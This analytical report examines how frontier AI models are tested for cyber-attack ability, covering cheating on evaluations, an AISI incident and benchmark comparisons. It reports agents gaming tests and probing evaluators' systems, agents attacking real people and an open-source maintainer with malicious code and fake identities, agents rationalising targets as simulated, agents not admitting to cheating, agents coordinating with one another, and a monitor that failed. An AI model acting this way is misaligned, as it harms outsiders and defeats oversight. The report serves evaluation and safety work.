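GPT-5.4's figure represents 67 of 475 runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. It thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

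These rates include failed attempts, so they reflect willingness more than skill and don't rank the models by how well they adapt. Some attempts also required little knowledge of the test. Searching the internet for a published solution is much the same on every task, whereas probing the evaluation software for the answer depends more on how that particular test works.

In one case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure, but the agent had run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

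Whether a solution counts as cheating depends on what the testers meant to allow. Their intent is fairly clear when they have planted an attack route in the range. Zero Energy had no planted route, so every successful attack was unintended in some sense, and only the scope of the task separated a clever attack from a prohibited one. The configuration error that gave agents a head start was inside the network they were attacking, so exploiting it was closer to ordinary hacking than to cheating.

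Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Agents that acted against real people

Soon after AISI published that analysis, some agents went much further. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of an old cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs by seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

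In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

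Faults in the test contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the task. The agents also had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. But AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

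The incident also showed that one run can affect another, although success rates are normally calculated as if runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. A later success may therefore depend on something that wasn't in the range when testing began.

A simple misunderstanding, in which the agents mistook the real internet for part of the exercise, doesn't account for their behaviour in the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found some support for this explanation when they recreated the test in simulation, as Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. But its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers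 asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

Anthropic found something similar in four incidents of its own. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

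Mythos 5 could evidently draw the right conclusion from the evidence, but it usually didn't while pursuing its goal. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. A test that scored only the agent's inferences during the attack would have underestimated its ability to draw them.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the test network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

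### Realism against safety

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring of tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

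The new monitoring should be able to block an action before it does harm. In July, AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm only after agents had begun acting against outsiders. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

AISI is also adding checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks should prevent some of the impossible tasks that seem to encourage cheating, but they can't work in the same way on a range like Zero Energy, which has no intended route.

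A human attacker would have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what an agent could do. But an agent with internet access can look up solutions or attack strangers. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recounts that some observers thought the danger should have been obvious, because OpenAI's models had already escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI (2026) now maintains that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

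The Australian government's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, using short-lived credentials, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. These precautions are sensible, but they can make a test less like a real attack. For example, a sealed range has to imitate the outside suppliers and cloud services that a real company depends on, which introduces many idiosyncrasies.

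It is particularly hard to isolate a test of adaptation while keeping it realistic. The simulated company should be full of local details for the agent to find, while the testers' own systems should reveal as little as possible. The agent can tell that it is in a test if the boundary between them is obvious, but may reasonably wonder which systems it is allowed to attack if it isn't.

Testers can reduce the danger by simulating the outside world as well. AISI did this in September and found that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But in such a test, an agent that believes its targets are simulated is right. In Anthropic's simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so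 only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because models also gave this excuse when it was false.

### What to do with the affected runs

How testers score these runs can change a result considerably. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 40 of 100 runs, 10 of them through a flaw in the test system. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count every success, 30% if they treat those 10 as failures, and 33% (30 out of 90) if they discard them.

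None of these figures is fully reliable. The first counts attacks the agent didn't carry out as successes, while the second assumes it couldn't have succeeded without the flaw. Discarding the runs that used the flaw is fair only if they were typical of the rest. If agents take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, the remaining runs will be on easier tasks and will overstate the agent's ability.

For its published results, AISI's staff read the records by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. As far as AISI knows, no reported success came from undetected cheating. It published the rates of attempted cheating separately. On Zero Energy, it disclosed the configuration error and still counted the successes, but left out the run that an infrastructure fault had cut short. ExploitGym is stricter because it requires the agent to use the intended flaw.

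All this depends on noticing the problem first. AISI warns that checking for cheating delays results and can, at worst, invalidate them. As an example, it cites METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, whose evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly affected by cheating. Automated checks can also fail. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

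A run that is useless for measuring attacking ability may still be good evidence of adaptation. An agent that works out how an unfamiliar grading system operates has arguably adapted more than one that follows a route that testers planted. Testers who discard such a run lose that evidence. AISI's separate figures preserve some of it by distinguishing between kinds of cheating, but they don't measure how much the agent had to work out about the test before trying to cheat.

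## Do generic scores predict success in a particular environment?

So far, generic scores have been fairly good at predicting which of two models will do better in a simulated network, but poor at predicting how often either will succeed. To justify measuring adaptation separately, evaluators would also need to find some models that score well on generic tests but adapt badly. Few published comparisons run the same models on both generic tests and simulated networks, and none was designed to isolate adaptation.

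### Irregular's three suites

In September 2026, Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three suites. The simplest, Atomic Challenges, has 22 short tasks in three areas: simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection.

CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios. To design one, Irregular studies a real incident, identifies the choices the attacker faced, and arranges them in an attack tree, a branching diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds a new network to match. The benchmark tests models at three levels: single tasks, sequences of steps along one branch, and whole attacks with several possible routes. Irregular says that whole attacks involve adaptation but single tasks don't. Separate scores for each level would help to show where a model's performance drops, but the September comparison gives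 only an overall average.

FrontierCyber uses real products. A challenge may require the agent to find a new flaw, or to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

| Suite | What varies between tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | The skill | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | The skill | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | The skill | 51% | 52% |
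| CyScenarioBench | The whole network | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | The product and its configuration | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

CyScenarioBench varies the environment most, because each scenario has its own layout and constraints. FrontierCyber varies the product but not the organisation around it. For example, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date mobile device could also change them. The model first studied the components and tested its idea on its own data, as an agent might when adapting to an unfamiliar network. But the flaw presumably exists on every device that runs the same software.

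The experiment with new addresses changed the environment while keeping the task the same, but no suite does this. A model's lower score on CyScenarioBench could therefore come from the length of the attacks, their difficulty or the unfamiliar networks.

### A ceiling effect or a separate ability

Astra beat Sol by 6 points in short simulated network attacks and by 32 points on CyScenarioBench. Sol scored 94% on the network attacks, so Astra couldn't have beaten it by more than 6 points there. The larger gap on CyScenarioBench therefore isn't enough to conclude that Astra has a new ability that short tasks fail to detect.

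A ceiling effect hides differences between models, but a separate ability should sometimes change which model scores higher. Astra scored higher in all five rows.

A rough calculation also supports the ceiling effect. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, so it helps to compare the odds of success, where p is the success rate:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p).

Astra's odds of success were 3.9 times Sol's on CyScenarioBench and 3.5 times Sol's on FrontierCyber. If its odds had also been 3.9 times Sol's on the short tasks, it would have scored about 98% in network attacks and 96% in finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 100% in both. Astra may therefore have improved on Sol about as much in those tasks as in the long scenarios, but the full improvement can't be measured because scores can't exceed 100%.

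Evasion is the exception. Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. The same improvement would have taken it to about 80%. This may be partly because 2 of the 22 short tasks were very hard. Astra never solved them, and both must have been evasion tasks because it averaged 100% in the other two areas. Even so, this is the best sign in Irregular's results that hacking skills can improve separately. But it is not evidence about adaptation, because Irregular tested evasion as a general skill.

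Comparing two models from the same developer is also a weak test. The newer model is likely to be better at most things, and with only two models, the ranking in the environment can only match the generic ranking or reverse it.

The short tasks were much less useful for predicting the size of the difference. On AISI's Zero Energy range, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Sol's 94% in simulated network attacks would have been a very misleading estimate of its chances there.

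Irregular's experts also did not reliably predict how difficult the FrontierCyber challenges below the top level, "Elite", would be for the models. Sol solved 14% of the challenges they expected to be easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any Elite challenges.

### AISI's expert tasks and The Last Ones

AISI's spring 2026 tests are another chance to compare rankings. Digital Watch gives expert-task scores for four models, shown here with the runs of The Last Ones that each had completed at about that time:

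| Model | Expert tasks | Completed runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | None reported |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range and GPT-5.5 was the second, and these two models also had the highest expert scores. Results on AgentCyberRange also agree somewhat with the expert scores. GPT-5.5 reached about twice as many network goals as Opus 4.7 did without hints, although Opus 4.7 refused to continue in some attempts.

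The order of the top two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, is uncertain on both of AISI's tests. If each model made 105 attempts at the expert tasks, which fits all four scores, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, which would put it ahead. On the range, AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, which would make the two equal.

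Mixing versions of a model can create a false divergence between generic scores and range results. Mythos Preview's 68.6% on generic tasks probably belongs to the earlier version, because when Digital Watch reported it, no model had completed Cooling Tower, which the newer version later did. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Pairing that result with the 68.6% makes Mythos Preview look slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on generic tasks but at least twice as good on the range.

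Token budgets are harder to match, since AISI allows far more tokens on a range than on a narrow task. AISI found that if it raises the limit on narrow tasks, models succeed too often for it to estimate the length of task they can handle.

Six of the longest narrow tasks, which would each take a human expert 8 to 12 hours, allow a closer comparison. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Yet with a budget of 100 million tokens, the newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

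The range is longer, at an estimated 14 to 20 hours, and AISI can't tell how quickly a model's reliability would fall beyond 12 hours. It also has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, so an agent has more local facts to learn and keep track of. The results show that a model can have a perfect record on long generic tasks and still fail often in one small, weakly defended network, but not how much the range's length and its local facts each contribute to those failures.

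### Open-weight models on the ranges

Open-weight models are the best evidence that rankings can diverge. AISI compared two of them with older closed models:

| Open-weight model | Performance on narrow tasks | Performance on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

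Each model did worse on the range than the closed model it had matched on the narrow tasks. The small token budget on the narrow tasks doesn't seem to explain this, because AISI found the same matches when it allowed 50 million tokens per task. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan as the attack grew longer, but AISI can't tell which from the step counts. Poor adaptation is a third possibility, but an agent that was generally bad at learning about a network would probably have fallen behind earlier.

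AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has so few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. That could have lowered their results more in long attacks, where performance depends more on the scaffold.

In July, AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another open-weight model from China. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The Decoder gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

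| Model | ExploitBench | Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (average) | 76.2% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 |

The order is the same on both tests, but there are only three rows, and one of them is an average over several models.

Narrow-task scores were misleading for some models. Kimi K3 didn't run code of its choice in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the leading US models did so in 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 carried out a whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, because an intruder doesn't need to break a modern browser's code to attack a weakly defended network. GLM-5.2, by contrast, did worse on the range than its narrow-task score suggested.

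### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen, an American consulting and technology company, has tested many more models on both finding flaws and breaking into a network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) presents the first results, for 18 models. Each model received a machine to attack from and issued its own commands, without a scaffold.

The flaw-finding score comes from two pieces of compiled software: a small program with a planted flaw, and a large software library, in real use, with a genuine, previously unpublished flaw. The models had no source code for either. The intrusion score measures how far a model gets through an attack on a Windows-based company network, from reconnaissance to full administrative control. Each model tried this with and without a stolen login. The overall index is the average of the two scores.

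Booz Allen reports that models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, while "every one of nine frontier API models scored zero" on the real one. (API models are those that customers use through an online service.) One leading model analysed the right component correctly but then judged it safe.

The report's account is confusing, however, because the same paragraph credits Anthropic's frontier models with identifying the real flaw, and Mythos 5 with understanding it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* suggests that the zero describes the scoring and not every attempt. Eight of the 18 models also scored zero overall for flaw-finding, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect results on the planted flaw.

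Even taken at face value, the result isn't evidence about adaptation. A flaw in a widely used library is the same wherever the library runs, so finding it takes general skill. The models may also have failed on the harder target because it had much more code to examine. The result does show that a test everyone passes can be useless for predicting performance on a harder one, which is the ceiling effect again. A test that nearly everyone fails doesn't distinguish between models either.

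The scores for flaw-finding and intrusion are more informative when compared across models. These are the ten models that scored above zero for flaw-finding:

| Model | Flaw-finding | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 |
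| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 |

The rank correlation between flaw-finding and intrusion, calculated here from the report's scores, is about 0.85 across all 18 models but only about 0.44 among the ten in the table. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

Much of the agreement therefore comes from the difference between strong and weak models. Among the stronger models, flaw-finding predicted intrusion poorly. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, ranked ninth of the ten in flaw-finding but second in intrusion.

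This result conflicts with other tests of intrusion, although it looks like the divergence that a separate ability would produce. Booz Allen scored GLM-5.2 well above Kimi K3 for intrusion, but Kimi K3 did better on both The Last Ones and RangeFactory's networks. The intrusion tests rank one of the few pairs of models they share in opposite orders, so the result falls short of Campbell and Fiske's standard.

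The intrusion test may also require fairly little adaptation. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that its Microsoft-based network resembles those of most companies that attackers break into, which tend to be simple. If that's right, the test is realistic partly because its network is ordinary. Booz Allen does credit Mythos with using what it discovered inside the network to find its own way to higher-level access. That sounds more like adaptation, but the published account is too brief to judge.

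### Scaffolds, updates and the sales pitch

Booz Allen's ranking might have been quite different if the models had used scaffolds. Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when the company gave it an attack harness, a scaffold designed for hacking. The Next Web identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, which had placed 15th out of 18 with an overall score of 13, against 80 for Mythos. Booz Allen didn't publish a score for Sonnet with the harness, so it's unclear how close Sonnet came to Mythos.

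The effect is plausible, since the same model's results also varied greatly between scaffolds in the ARTEMIS study. It limits what any score for a bare model can predict. A company worried about its own network needs to know what a model could do there with the best scaffold an attacker might use. Booz Allen hasn't tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimised scaffolds.

The ranking also went out of date quickly. Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum that replaced some of the original rankings. Less than a week after the first results, Sanabria wrote that GPT-6 Astra had become the second model, after Mythos, to take over the network reliably. This fits Irregular's finding that Astra was well ahead of Sol.

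By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, three of which had reached its highest level of autonomy. Claude Opus 5 had taken the lead and gained full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login. The highest intrusion score among American models was still 86, the same as Mythos's in the first ranking. If a model that succeeds in every attempt scores no higher than that, scores on the intrusion test may already be close to their maximum.

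Refusals also affected the index. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because their developers hadn't given Booz Allen special access. Booz Allen could still test such models on finding flaws, but their overall scores are a poor guide to how well they could break into a network.

The company also has a commercial interest, since it released the first report (Booz Allen, 2026) alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. Booz Allen recommends such defences and reports that a coordinated set reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently verified this figure. The commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the report's urgency than to doubt its ranking, because the product would sell equally well whichever model came first. Sanabria had more practical complaints,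 including that the report omits the cost of the attacks.

### The case for a single general ability

A sceptic could expect better tests to show the same thing as existing ones, even if the results were cleaner. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, whatever the subject. A single general ability could explain this, and adapting to an unfamiliar network might just be one use of that ability.

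Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

The first of these sums captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it was close to an overall average. The second was borderline statistically significant, and the rest captured no more variation than one would expect from random data. As far as Epoch AI can tell, the variation that the first sum doesn't capture is therefore mostly noise rather than undiscovered abilities.

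Separate figures from Epoch AI support the same conclusion. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI's notes on its method reverse the last two figures, but the difference is small either way.

Evaluators already rely on this pattern. CAISI based its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone because the way the model was hosted limited what testers could run, and the score has a wide margin of error. In its review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, and most of them measured how well models build exploits. These shortcuts are reasonable if one ability explains nearly all of a model's performance, but both could miss adaptation if it is a separate ability.

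### Why the general factor doesn't settle it

Abilities can be separate and still share a general factor. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. People who are good with words also tend to be good with numbers, but someone can still be much better at one than the other.

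Epoch AI found a hint of this in its second component. Relative to their general ability, models that scored high on it did well on computer-use and agentic tasks and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". One of the benchmarks with the greatest weight was The Agent Company, in which agents do office work at a simulated software firm. The clearest sign of a second dimension therefore comes partly from tests in which a model has to act in an environment, which is where one would look for adaptation. But the evidence is weak, and the component could just reflect Anthropic's training priorities.

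Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, and benchmark scores would look almost the same under either. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

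In the deep world, a high generic hacking score would be good evidence that a model can also adapt to a particular environment. In the contingent world, this would hold only while developers kept training both abilities together. If a developer stopped doing so, its model could be excellent at puzzles but poor at learning an unfamiliar network, and generic scores would not reveal the difference.

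Comparing old and new models together also inflates the correlations, since newer models tend to beat much older ones on nearly any test. Epoch AI gives this as a limitation of its own figures and notes that rankings might differ more between benchmarks covering a narrower period. The choice of models also affects Booz Allen's results, where removing the eight models that scored zero for flaw-finding roughly halved the correlation between flaw-finding and intrusion.

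Epoch AI's correlations also provide little direct evidence about hacking. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no category for cybersecurity. Scores on science and programming tests tend to correlate, which makes it more likely that scores on puzzles and cyber ranges do too, but establishing that would still require comparing them across many models.

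The shortage of environments is at least as serious as the shortage of models, because repeated runs on one network can't show how success varies between organisations. CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios, the AISI figures above mostly come from The Last Ones, and Booz Allen's intrusion test uses only one kind of network. RangeFactory has more than a thousand networks but results for only four models. The four ranked in the same order at every network size, but those results are averages, so a generally weaker model could still have done best on some individual networks.
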